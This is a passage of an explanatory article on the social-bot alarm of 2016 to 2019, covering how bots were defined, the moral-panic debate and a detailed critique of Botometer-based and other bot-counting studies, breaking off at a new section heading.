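# How the social-bot alarm of 2016 to 2019 shaped later AI disclosure rules

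## What social bots were, and why they caused alarm after 2016

A social bot is a social-media account that is run wholly or largely by software and posts, shares or follows as if it were a person. Computer scientists began writing about such accounts around 2010, mostly as a source of spam. After the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016, researchers, journalists and legislators came to believe that automated accounts were swaying voters. In 2018 California passed the first US law requiring that some bots be identified as bots, and governments have since placed similar requirements on companies that offer chatbots or tools for generating text and images. It is unclear how much of that later law grew out of the alarm of 2016 to 2019, and whether beliefs about the simple bots of that time hold for machines that can write and converse.

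### What the bots of 2016 did

Most social bots were simple programs that could not hold a conversation. They ran mainly on Twitter, because the company gave outside programmers an open interface through which a program could post, repost and follow accounts without anyone using the website. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) explains that the typical bot was a script that posted prewritten messages or copied other users' messages in a predictable way.

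Such a script could still be useful to its owner by posting on a schedule, day and night. A few hundred scripts could retweet one message or hashtag until it looked popular. They could also flood a hashtag to make it useless, as a bot campaign did in Russia in 2011 when activists were using Twitter to discuss an election. People also sold scripts to inflate follower counts.

*The bot scare*, by the bot-maker Kazemi (2019), describes an odd side effect of the trade in followers. Sellers make fake accounts look plausible by giving each one a home town and having it follow local politicians and newspapers, as real residents do. Politicians therefore collect fake followers they never bought. After a Portland newspaper reported that 63% of the Oregon governor's followers were fake, the city's mayor asked the US Department of Justice to investigate foreign interference. When Kazemi applied the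 same standard to the newspaper's own account, 42% of its followers counted as fake.

Building a bot took little skill. A writer for The Daily Dot paid $29 for a subscription to an outside application and set up an account called Botz Rule. It answered phrases like "i hate bots" with canned lines, mostly from films, and retweeted anything that contained the word "bot", about once a minute. It followed 99 people within an hour or so, and Twitter suspended it within days. Many bots were benign, and Nieman Lab (2022) lists some that pass on news, send disaster alerts or help with research.

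People often confuse social bots with four other things. One is trolls, which in this debate means people who post under false identities, often for pay. The best-known employer of trolls was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which had 400 to 500 staff when the reporter Adrian Chen exposed it in 2015. *A View from the Digital Trenches* (Schafer, 2018) gives an example of their work. On 2 August 2017, people in St Petersburg used at least 11 Twitter accounts posing as Americans to call for the dismissal of the US national security adviser, H.R. McMaster. One of the accounts claimed to be the unofficial voice of Tennessee Republicans.

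A mixed account, which researchers often call a "cyborg", is run by both a person and a program. The category has no clear boundary, and Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether it includes anyone who schedules tweets in advance, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically while an editor checks it occasionally. During the 2017 British general election, some volunteers let software post from their real profiles for political purposes.

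A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a user, who usually sought it out. The first famous one, ELIZA, dates from the 1960s and played a psychotherapist using set phrases. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write fluent new text, and current chatbots are built on it. It is a component that can be used to answer questions on a company's website or to run a network of social bots. *Bots and Moral Panic* (Graham, 2025) opens with an example of the second use, in which the marine scientist Terry Hughes uncovered accounts using ChatGPT to post about the Great Barrier Reef. In 2018 one could tell a chatbot from a social bot by whether it could hold a conversation, but this no longer works because language models can run both.

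### One word for many things

Gorwa and Guilbeault, then at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania, wrote their paper because legislators were drafting rules about bots while nobody agreed on what a bot was. They sorted what people called bots into six kinds.

| Kind | What it is | Who or what operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers and scrapers | Programs that download and index web pages, as search engines do | Software |
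| Chatbots | Programs that converse in text or speech | Software |
| Spambots | Hijacked computers that send junk mail; also scripts and accounts that post advertisements | Mostly software |
| Social bots | Automated accounts on social media, usually posing as people | Software |
| Sockpuppets and trolls | False identities on social media | People |
| Cyborgs | Accounts that combine automation with human control | Both |

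Journalists and researchers often used "bot" for things that were not social bots. Writers on political bots often opened with the statistic that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but those bots are mostly crawlers, which don't communicate with voters. In one well-known experiment on racist harassment, the "bots" were accounts that the researcher controlled by hand. American and British journalists treated "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" as synonyms. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies (2022)*, a critique of work that relied on the most popular bot detector, points out that researchers used "social bot" and "automated account" interchangeably, although by their own definition an account must do more than run automatically to count as a social bot. Counts of automated accounts therefore don't measure the number of social bots.

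Gorwa and Guilbeault recommend asking how a given bot works, what it can do, and what people use it for, instead of relying on a fixed definition. They argue that lawmakers care mostly about use, but that rules tend to target how bots work. Foreign governments and anti-corruption activists in Latin America use the same automation. Twitter removed ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism, apparently because it had exceeded a technical limit.

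The public's use of the word drifted further. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected some 22 million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained "bot". They trained a classifier on 2,000 hand-labelled examples to identify replies that accused another user of being a bot, and it found more than 9 million. Accusations made up an average of 17.4% of the replies before 2017 and 46.3% from 2017 on. The words most associated with "bot" also changed. Up to 2016 they included "software", "script" and "machine", but in 2017 these gave way to "troll", "idiot" and "moron", followed by "russian" in 2018. By 2021 most of the biggest clusters of accused tweets were about political topics such as elections, vaccines and masks. The data exclude deleted tweets and other languages, and the timing does not prove that the political alarm caused the shift,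 but the two coincide closely.

Kazemi noticed the same thing without using statistics. Critics called David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting who became a campaigner, a "paid bot", though he had appeared on television and was plainly human. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation, told The Daily Dot that the most lasting effect of the 2016 campaign was the use of "bot" as an insult to dismiss people one disagrees with.

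### From two votes to the first laws

Political bots were in use before 2016. In a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, a small network of automated accounts smeared one of the candidates. But the votes for Brexit in June 2016 and Donald Trump that November surprised many people, and academic papers soon offered bots as part of the explanation. "Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion," by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara, appeared the same month Trump was elected.

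At first the press paid more attention to "fake news", meaning invented stories that earned advertising money. During 2017 attention moved to Russia. In September the New York Times ran "The Fake Americans Russia Created to Influence the Election", and by the end of October Fox News had run a headline about "Russian trolls and bots" disrupting democracy. That autumn congressional committees questioned Facebook and Twitter. Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, called the Russian activity "an assault on democracy", a phrase that Reason (2018), a libertarian magazine, quoted as an example of hysteria. Twitter announced that it had suspended more than 117,000 "malicious applications" in four months and was catching over 450,000 suspicious logins a day. These figures did not measure how many bots had reached voters.

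In January 2018 the New York Times published its investigation of "follower factories", businesses that sold fake followers. It showed that a commercial market for fake followers existed independently of the Kremlin. In February the special counsel Robert Mueller indicted the Internet Research Agency and 13 Russians, and CNN reported that Russian bots were promoting guns after the Parkland shooting.

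Many such reports drew on Hamilton 68, an online dashboard that summarised the activity of 600 Twitter accounts. These included Russian state outlets, pro-Russian patriots and accounts that boosted either. The organisation behind the dashboard did not disclose how many were automated. Its spokesman Bret Schafer said in April 2018 that bots were only a small portion and that headlines about Russian bots pushing particular topics were "inherently inaccurate". According to Columbia Journalism Review, Newsweek cited the dashboard for a story about a Russian campaign against Senator Al Franken and later took the story down.

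The BOT Act reached the California Senate on 5 February 2018, the governor signed it on 28 September, and it took effect on 1 July 2019, according to the legislative tracker Digital Policy Alert. In June 2018 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a similar federal bill.

A second round of disclosure rules followed between 2024 and 2026. The most far-reaching is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. These rules mainly cover chatbots and AI-generated content, not fake Twitter accounts.

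### The dispute over "moral panic"

Sociologists use "moral panic" for a public alarm out of proportion to its object. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of the British reaction to seaside disturbances by two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) lists the five features in the standard textbook account: concern, hostility towards a group of villains, broad consensus, disproportion, and volatility, meaning that the alarm can rise and fade quickly. Garland adds that alarmed people see the villain as a symptom of wider decay.

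Several writers have seen a moral panic in the reaction to fake news and bots after 2016. Carlson, a journalism scholar, studied how the American press condemned fake news in November 2016 and coined the term "informational moral panic" for it. Carlson argues that the anxiety was less about particular culprits than about social media displacing traditional journalism. Graham extends the idea to bots, arguing that people worried about authenticity and failing institutions cast bots as deviant outsiders who are eroding democracy, and so overlook both the many mundane things bots do and the platforms' own interest in selling attention. Kazemi compares the episode to the Red Scare of 1919. Gallwitz and Kreil go furthest in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, holding that there is no evidence social bots exist.

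Others think the term "moral panic" belittles a real danger. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on how people and machines interact, states flatly that Twitter bots significantly influence public opinion and elections. In *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, the security firm New Knowledge analysed material supplied by the Senate Intelligence Committee, so the existence of a covert operation is not in doubt. An article republished by the Social Science Research Council says that some scholars call the worry about misinformation a moral panic, while most agree that there is a major problem but disagree about what it is.

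Part of this quarrel is about two different things, human trolls and automated accounts. Trolls did most of the work in the best-documented covert operation. That operation shows that foreigners secretly meddled in American politics, but not that automated accounts swayed anyone, and a law requiring bots to identify themselves would not have covered employees in St Petersburg who wrote the posts themselves. How much influence the trolls had is also disputed. In March 2018 the public radio station WUSF (2018) introduced Chen, who had exposed them, as one of two New Yorker writers sceptical of the dominant story. *From Panic to Policy (2024)* argues that fears of foreign propaganda in general may be misplaced, because the link between what people read and what they think remains unclear.

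A moral panic can be about a real problem, as Aguerri, Gatti and Jiménez (2025) insist in *Moral panics in social media times*. They want to compare the problem with the media's picture of it. Garland warns that people who use the term crudely lose sight of the problem altogether, and gives the example of Philip Jenkins, a historian of moral panics who set out to debunk fears about child pornography online and concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

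The alarm over bots clearly had most of the marks of a panic, including concern, hostility and a rapid rise. Consensus was broad in 2017 but was already weakening by the spring of 2018. Disproportion matters most, but nobody can judge it without knowing how many bots there were and what they achieved. Garland writes that panics often leave laws behind, but that a real problem, once visible, may be enough to explain the laws that follow. Showing that the bot scare was excessive would therefore not by itself show that it produced today's rules.

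### Five assumptions

The case for making bots identify themselves rests on five assumptions, all of them open to evidence.

1. **Either a machine or a person runs an account.** Platform records and the testimony of operators can show how many accounts were mixed.
2. **Software can find and count the machine accounts.** The test is to run a bot detector on accounts whose operators are already known, and to see how many people it labels as bots and how many bots it misses.
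3. **Bots mislead people because people do not know they face a machine.** Experiments can present the same message as coming from a person or from a program and compare the effect. Trolls are a useful check, since their readers are right that they face a human being and wrong about which one.
4. **Telling people removes the harm.** This calls for randomised trials of labels that measure what people afterwards believe and do, because noticing a label is not the same as discounting the message.
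5. **Authorities can enforce the duty against those who mean to deceive.** The evidence is the record of enforcement: which cases officials have brought, against whom, and whether any covert operator has ever labelled its accounts.

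## Counting bots with software, 2016 to 2018

Outside researchers could see only a Twitter account's public profile and posts, not who or what was running it, so they counted accounts that behaved as they expected a bot to behave. A team from Indiana University and the University of Southern California (USC) trained software to recognise bots from examples. A group based at Oxford University counted accounts that posted very often. The best-known figures of these years came from one of these two methods.

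### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer, first called BotOrNot, was a free online tool that scored any public Twitter account from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that more closely resembled bots. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol, Ferrara and colleagues describe how they built it.

Varol and colleagues started from about 15,000 accounts that earlier researchers had identified as bots and 16,000 that those researchers had verified as human. The earlier researchers had found the bots with a "honeypot", a decoy that attracts spammers. For each account, Varol and colleagues downloaded up to 200 recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. From these they computed 1,150 numbers, called features. Some come from the profile, such as the account's age, its number of followers and whether it still has the default picture. Others describe when the account posts,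 whom it retweets, which parts of speech it uses and how happy or angry its words are.

The team then trained a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the account posts more than a certain number of tweets an hour, and then classifies the account as a bot or not. The score is roughly the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. It measures how closely the account resembles the example bots, so an account can score high without direct evidence that software runs it.

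When Varol and colleagues tested the software on examples they had held back, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 95% of the time. But the examples were several years old, and the team expected newer bots to be harder to spot. They therefore drew 3,000 accounts from a recent sample, 300 from each tenth of the score range. They and four volunteers looked at each profile and labelled it human, bot or undecided. The annotators had examples but no precise rules, and spent a little over half a minute on each account. When two of them judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time.

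On these newer accounts the figure fell from 95% to 85%, then rose to 94% after the team retrained the software on both sets of examples. The old honeypot bots had typically scored around 0.9 and humans around 0.1, while the newer bots clustered around 0.6. In all these tests the team treated the annotators' opinions as the truth when measuring the software's errors.

### From 15% to 48 million

To estimate how common bots were, Varol and colleagues scored about 14 million accounts. They drew the accounts from roughly a tenth of all public tweets, which they monitored for three months from October 2015. They kept only accounts with English-language profiles and at least 200 tweets in total, at least 90 of them from those three months.

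To turn scores into a count, the researchers had to choose a cut-off above which an account would be classed as a bot. They tried different cut-offs on the labelled accounts and kept the one that sorted the most accounts correctly. The estimated share of bots depended on the training examples. Software trained only on the old honeypot bots gave an estimate of 9%, because it was less sensitive to newer bots. Software trained on the newly labelled accounts gave estimates of up to 15%.

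Varol and colleagues concluded that any such estimate depends heavily on how one defines a bot and how sophisticated the bots are. They thought that even an estimate of 15% might be too low, since clever bots could have fooled the annotators. They also reported that, at the best cut-off, the software labelled 15% of the human accounts as bots and 11% of the bots as human. The accounts it mistook for bots included those of unusually active users, people who tweeted in several languages, and organisations with several operators.

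The team also wrote that it was unclear how to label mixed accounts. When they grouped accounts by behaviour, one of the three groups with high bot scores consisted of accounts that often used applications to share activity from services such as YouTube and Instagram. Some may have belonged to people who had stopped using Twitter but left the application connected.

Varol and colleagues give only percentages in their paper. The famous figure of about 48 million comes from multiplying Twitter's 319 million monthly active users by the higher estimate, 15%, as Axios' *Almost 48 million Twitter accounts are bots* explains. The lower estimate of 9% would have given about 29 million. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where Ferrara worked, nevertheless wrote in *Twitter Bot Analysis Receives Wide Media Coverage* (2017) that the paper "asserts that as many as 48 million" active users were likely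 bots. It also reported that more than 60 news outlets covered the story within three days.

The multiplication applies a result from 14 million accounts to a population more than 20 times as large. Within the sample, 15% comes to about 2 million accounts. Every account in the sample tweeted about once a day or more and had an English-language profile, whereas a monthly active user need not post anything. Twitter reported in its letter to shareholders for the last quarter of 2016 that 252 million of its 319 million users were outside the United States. Nobody had measured the share of bots among users who did not post or who tweeted in other languages, so the true total could have been lower or higher than 48 million.

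Journalists also changed what the 48 million figure described. Varol and colleagues had counted accounts controlled by software, including harmless ones that pass on news, and Axios quoted a Twitter spokesman calling some of these bots "extremely beneficial". Ten months later *The Follower Factory*, the New York Times investigation of the trade in fake followers (Confessore, 2018), reported that by some calculations as many as 48 million users were automated accounts "designed to simulate real people", and that Twitter put the number far lower. By then Senator Mark Warner had cited the 48 million in a written question to Twitter.

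### Bots in the election conversation

Bessi and Ferrara had already used the same tool on tweets about the 2016 presidential race. For *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016), they used 23 hashtags and keywords to collect 20.7 million tweets, posted by nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October.

Twitter limited how fast outsiders could request data, so Bessi and Ferrara scored only the 50,000 most active accounts, which made up about 2% of the accounts but had written some 60% of the tweets. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software labelled 7,183 accounts as bots and 40,163 as human. It left 2,654 undecided because their scores were too close to the cut-off or the accounts no longer existed. The 7,183 bots had posted 2.3 million tweets.

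Excluding undecided accounts, bots made up about 15% of the accounts scored and wrote about 18.5% of those accounts' tweets. Bessi and Ferrara applied these shares to the whole collection and estimated that more than 400,000 bots had written 3.8 million tweets, nearly a fifth of the conversation. They considered the sample large enough for this, but the extrapolation assumes that the remaining 2.7 million accounts, which had posted about three election tweets each, contained the same proportion of bots as the 50,000 most prolific. Without the extrapolation, the bots they found account for about 11% of all the tweets collected.

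"Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion" described the flagged accounts as "likely bots" and said that a large fraction of users "may not be human". A USC Viterbi press release was firmer, stating that robots, not people, had produced 3.8 million tweets.

Bessi and Ferrara also used hashtags to sort some accounts by the candidate they supported. They counted 1,867 bots among 17,202 pro-Trump accounts (11%) and 590 among 7,112 pro-Clinton accounts (8%). In this subset, Trump had about three times as many bots as Clinton, but also more than twice as many human supporters.

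### The Oxford posting rule

The Oxford group's Computational Propaganda project used no trained software. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) collected tweets with election hashtags from 1 to 9 November 2016 for *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, and analysed 18.9 million of them, from 3.7 million accounts. They called an account highly automated if it averaged at least 50 posts a day with one of those hashtags, or 450 over the nine days.

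This rule is easy to apply and repeat, but frequent posting does not prove that an account is a bot. The paper acknowledges that very active people might reach the limit, especially by retweeting, and that some bots lie dormant and would not reach it. It notes that probably not all the accounts above the limit were bots, but it uses "bot" and "highly automated account" side by side, and its abstract refers to "political bot activity" reaching an all-time high.

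Only 4,160 accounts met the rule, about one in 900, yet they produced 17.9% of the tweets, or roughly 90 election tweets a day each. The 20 most active accounts averaged more than 1,300 a day, which is hard to explain without software. The rule treated an account that posted 55 times a day the same way.

The group's other well-known result was that highly automated accounts posted five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one. The ratio compares tweets, not numbers of bots. In the memo's data, highly automated accounts posted 22.9% of the 10.4 million tweets that carried only pro-Trump hashtags, or about 2.4 million, and 13.6% of the 3.6 million with only pro-Clinton hashtags, or about 490,000, which gives a ratio of 4.9. Much of the gap reflects the greater volume of pro-Trump tweets overall, since accounts below the limit also posted about 2.6 pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one.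 The rest is due to heavier use of very active accounts on the Trump side.

Tweets were classified as pro-Trump or pro-Clinton by their hashtags alone. The pro-Trump list included plain "#Trump" and the pro-Clinton list included plain "#Clinton", so a tweet attacking a candidate could be counted as supporting that candidate.

Kollanyi and colleagues wrote that the gap widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by election day. Their figures for the three debates and the election were 4.4, 4.2, 6.9 and 4.9, so the gap peaked around the third debate and then narrowed. The share of all tweets from highly automated accounts rose from 23% at the first debate to 27% at the third, then fell to 18% around the election. Kollanyi and colleagues attributed the fall partly to the longer sampling period for the election and partly to operators who switched accounts off after the vote. They read the timing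 as evidence that campaigners had used automation deliberately, although neither they nor Bessi and Ferrara identified who ran the accounts.

The group's *Junk News and Bots during the German Parliamentary Election*, which covers ten days in September 2017, reports that highly automated accounts produced only a small fraction of the traffic and that political bots had a minor effect overall.

### Two-thirds of links

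The highest bot percentage published in this period came from the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington. *Bots in the Twittersphere* (Wojcik, Messing and colleagues, 2018) reported that bots had posted 66% of all tweeted links to popular websites.

For its 2018 report "Bots in the Twittersphere", the Pew Research Center took a random 1% sample of public tweets from the summer of 2017 and listed 2,315 of the websites that users linked to most. It then collected about 1.2 million links to those sites, posted over about six weeks by 140,545 accounts with English-language profiles, and ran every account through Botometer. It called any account that scored 0.43 or higher a "suspected bot", a term it chose because the tool could be wrong.

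Suspected bots posted 90% of the links to pornographic sites, 76% of those to sports sites and 66% of those to news sites. Among news sites, their share was highest for those that mostly repackage other outlets' stories (89%) and relatively low for those with political content (57%). They posted 41% of the links to political sites with mostly liberal audiences and 44% of the links to those with mostly conservative ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of all links to news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted 6%.

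Pew's 66% does not contradict the 15% of Varol and colleagues, because it is a share of links rather than accounts. An account that posts a hundred links a day counts a hundred times as much as one that posts a single link a day. A newspaper account that automatically tweets each new article could also count as a suspected bot. When Wojcik and colleagues removed the 1,981 suspected bots that were known news bots or that Twitter had verified as authentic, the share stayed at 66%. They did not judge whether the bots were good or bad, or measure how many people saw or clicked on the links.

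The researchers checked the tool in several ways. Twitter later suspended accounts they had labelled as bots at 4.6 times the rate of the others. The suspension figures imply that about four in ten accounts in the study counted as bots, a far larger share than in any of the other studies, though this study included only accounts that shared links. A search of the profiles for words such as "bot" and "automated" found only 636 accounts, which means that few bots identified themselves.

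### Where to draw the line

Botometer's makers advised against treating every account above a fixed score as a bot, writing on the tool's website that this "is probably not the best way to think about it" (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020, *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*). But researchers who wanted to report a percentage of bots had to choose a cutoff, and different researchers chose different ones.

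Pew took its cut-off of 0.43 from Botometer's developers, who had found that values between 0.43 and 0.49 sorted the most accounts correctly. A cut-off near 0.5 worked well for older, simpler bots, and a lower one for newer bots. Pew's staff then labelled 100 accounts and found that 0.37 worked best. On 206 accounts that other researchers had labelled, the best cut-off was 0.42, which sorted about 78% of them correctly. Engadget's *Study says Twitter bots share 66 percent of links to popular websites* (2018) noted that Botometer treated scores between 0.40 and 0.60 as uncertain. It also mentioned the technology journalist Rob Pegoraro, who wrote all his own tweets and scored 0.37. He counted as human under Pew's cut-off of 0.43, but would have counted as a bot at 0.37, the best cut-off for the accounts Pew's staff had labelled.

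Keller and Klinger (2019), in *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, used a much stricter cut-off, counting only accounts that scored above 0.76 as bots. They examined the Twitter followers of seven German parties, 638,674 accounts before the 2017 campaign and 838,026 during it, and found that the share of bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9%. Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.25 on a different Botometer scale, the "complete automation probability", so the lower number does not make it more lenient than 0.43 on the ordinary scale.

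| Study | Accounts it examined | What counted as a bot | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kollanyi and colleagues | 3.7 million that used election hashtags | 450 posts in nine days | 17.9% of tweets |
| Bessi and Ferrara | The 50,000 most active of 2.8 million | Score above 0.5 | 15% of accounts, 19% of tweets |
| Varol and colleagues | 14 million active English-language accounts | Most accurate cut-off for each version | 9% to 15% of accounts |
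| Wojcik and colleagues | 140,545 that linked to popular sites | Score of 0.43 or more | 66% of links |
| Keller and Klinger | Followers of seven German parties | Score above 0.76 | 7.1%, then 9.9% of accounts |

Raising the cut-off lowers the bot count or leaves it unchanged, depending on how many accounts score between the old and new cut-offs. Bessi and Ferrara argued that a cut-off above 0.5 would have made little difference to their result, because most scores fell between 0.2 and 0.5. By the same reasoning, a cut-off below 0.5 could have made a large difference.

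Whether software overcounts or undercounts bots depends on its recall (the share of real bots it flags) and its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots). Recall divided by precision equals the number of flagged accounts divided by the true number of bots. In Pew's test on 100 accounts, the 0.37 cut-off had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.82. The count would have been about 5% too high because the people mistaken for bots slightly outnumbered the bots the software missed.

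At a strict cut-off these errors no longer cancel out. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser took accounts they knew to be human or automated, scored them with the 2019 version of Botometer, and simulated a population in which 15% were bots. With a cut-off of 0.76, recall was about 0.20 and precision 0.59, so a researcher would have reported about 5% bots, a third of the true share. With a cut-off of 0.25 on the automation probability, recall was 0.29 and precision 0.55, which gives about 8%. The choice of cut-off can therefore change the reported share severalfold for the same accounts. Even with the 0.76 cut-off, about four in ten of the flagged accounts were human.

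### What the platforms counted

Twitter's own figure was much lower. In *Questions for the Record* (January 2018), its written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the company estimated that "false or spam accounts" made up less than 5% of its monthly active users, based on a review of a representative sample.

Twitter argued that outsiders overestimated the problem, "sometimes by large orders of magnitude". Its staff could see email addresses, phone numbers and login histories, whereas Botometer depended on people's guesses about public profiles. Outsiders who collected tweets through Twitter's programming interface also picked up posts that the company had already hidden from users. These objections are reasonable and apply especially to counts of election tweets, but the gap between 5% and 15% is only a factor of three.

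The company was also counting false or spam accounts rather than automated ones. Its count would exclude an automated account that openly posts earthquake warnings but include a troll's false account run by a person. Twitter's denominator included users who never posted, while Varol and colleagues looked only at frequent posters. Both figures could therefore be correct.

An older figure from Twitter caused similar confusion. Varol and colleagues cite a 2014 filing with the US financial regulator as an estimate that 5% to 8.5% of users were bots. But the 8.5% described accounts that behaved like bots when they contacted Twitter's servers, as the trade publication Marketing Dive reported when the figure resurfaced in 2017. An ordinary user's account can do this through an application that checks for new messages automatically.

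Facebook published estimates of duplicate and false accounts. These categories could include a person's second profile or a profile for a pet, even though no software was running it.

Twitter kept the information behind its 5% estimate confidential, citing users' privacy, so nobody outside the company could check it. Varol and colleagues published their labelled accounts, which allowed other researchers to test Botometer on them.

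## Testing the bot detectors

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser ran such a test in 2019. Every midnight from 3 March to 2 June, their script used Botometer to score 4,583 accounts already labelled as human or automated. Some were private, deleted or empty, which left 4,134 accounts and almost 375,000 scores.

### Scoring known bots and known humans

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser mostly chose easy cases. Their sample included members of Congress and of the German parliament, who are public figures. Most of the bots that the two researchers collected themselves came from Botwiki, a catalogue of creative bots, and were identified as bots in their profiles. Varol and colleagues had labelled the remaining accounts in the sample by hand, and some of these had been used to train Botometer.

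| Accounts | Number | Crossed the 0.76 cut-off at least once in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | 502 | 0.6% |
| Members of the German parliament | 516 | 7.4% |
| Humans labelled by Varol and colleagues | 1,462 | 3.1% |
| Bots labelled by Varol and colleagues | 699 | 13.9% |
| Self-declared bots, mostly English | 928 | 27.2% |
| German-language bots | 27 | 22.2% |

Botometer scored a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human 85% of the time. Varol and colleagues had reported 94% for their retrained software. Botometer did best at separating bots from members of Congress (93%) and worst at separating them from German politicians (about 76%).

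The German result matters because Keller and Klinger had used Botometer to count bots among the followers of German parties. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser simulated a population of 85% German politicians and 15% bots, and applied Keller and Klinger's cut-off of 0.76. Only 24% of the accounts above the cut-off were bots, and about 90% of the bots fell below it. Politicians are not typical followers of a party, so the exact rates may be different for followers.

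Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore looked at all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. One had linked her Facebook account to Twitter so that her posts appeared on both. Most of the others had not been tweeting.

The scores also changed from day to day. More than a quarter of the self-declared bots were above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, although nothing suggests that they had different operators on those days. With the other cut-off that researchers used, a "complete automation probability" of 0.25, the figure was 37.5%. Most studies scored each account once, so a team repeating the work a month later could find a different number of bots among the same accounts.

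### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Even a small error rate can badly distort a count when bots are rare. Suppose a platform has one million accounts, 2% of them bots, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of people. It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 bots, but also 98,000 of the 980,000 people. A researcher who counts the 116,000 flagged accounts will report that 11.6% of accounts are bots, nearly six times the true share. About 85% of the flagged accounts belong to people. If the platform had no bots, the detector would still flag 100,000 accounts, and the researcher would report that 10% were bots.

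The error can be corrected if the detector's error rates are known. Let *p* be the true share of bots, *t* the share of bots that the detector flags, and *f* the share of people it flags. The share of all accounts that it flags is then *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In the example this is (11.6% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 2%, which is correct. But the answer is very sensitive to *f*. If the researcher believes the detector wrongly flags 8% of people instead of 10%, the estimate more than doubles, to 4.4%, and if they believe it wrongly flags 11.6%, the estimate is zero.

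Botometer's *f* varied so widely that no single correction would have worked for all the groups tested. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil report that it flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018, with a cut-off of 0.5. In May 2019 it flagged 0.4% of them, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training examples in the meantime. That same month it flagged 10.5% of a set of accounts related to NASA, 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa.

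Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the usual way of counting bots is circular. Classifying an account as a bot requires an assumption, stated or not, about how common bots are. Botometer's ordinary score is calculated as if about half of accounts were bots, and its "complete automation probability" uses a figure of 15%, which came from an earlier version of Botometer. Moving the cut-off has the same effect as changing the assumption, so a researcher who expects many bots will choose a low cut-off and find many.

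This objection is sound against researchers who only count the flagged accounts, but not against those who also check a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts by hand and correct the total. Pew Research Center came closer to this than most, since its staff labelled some of the accounts in its study.

### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Congress members and hobby bots are unusual accounts, so tests on them can't show how many of the accounts labeled as bots in a published study really were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil tried to find out by looking at the labeled accounts. Most researchers would not share their lists, so for one study Gallwitz and Kreil had to produce their own.

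Keller and Klinger used Botometer with a cut-off of 0.76 to look for bots among the Twitter followers of seven German parties, and reported a share of 9.9% for the 2017 campaign. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the followers of the same parties and scored the 521,991 who had ever tweeted. With the same cut-off, Botometer flagged 270,572 of them, or 51.8%. It seems unlikely that bots multiplied fivefold after an election, and changes in the software or in who was counted are a more plausible explanation.

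Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, for a sample of 109. They read the tweets, checked which applications had sent them and looked for odd timing. They judged that none of the 109 was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and a new account with a single tweet reliably got a score near the maximum. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and got no answer. Others had been inactive for months or years. Six had posted from a mobile game that rewarded players for tweeting their progress.

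From this they concluded that the best estimate of the number of social bots following German parties was zero, not 83,000. Their sample does not support quite so strong a claim. Even with no bots among the 109 accounts, up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,300, could have been bots. They also did not check any accounts that Botometer had scored as human, although in their own tests it scored 60.7% of the bots listed on Botwiki as human. Still, the sample is strong evidence that the great majority of flagged accounts belonged to people.

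In the second study, Dunn and colleagues scored 5.1 million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, counted 197,971 as bots, and concluded that bots played only a limited role. Gallwitz and Kreil had the original list and checked every 1,500th account counted as a bot, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed, and they judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be run by people without any automation. These people included a former director at the World Health Organization, a trauma surgeon and several paediatricians. At least two of the accounts were in the study because they had retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that contained the word "vaccinations".

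The other five accounts used some automation. One was a feed of Dutch research jobs, and another reposted tweets about green energy. None of the five spread claims against vaccines. Some of the 11 missing accounts may have been bots, because Twitter deletes bots, but even if all 11 were, about 88% of the sample would still have been human.

Two other teams reached similar results, though neither set out to test Botometer. L. He and colleagues examined 500 accounts that had tweeted about masks during the pandemic and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29 of the accounts. Poddar and colleagues wanted to remove bots from a sample of 675 accounts, and Botometer gave 68 of them a score of 0.5 or more. The team checked those 68 and found only one automated account, which shared articles from a personal blog.

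### What the software learned from

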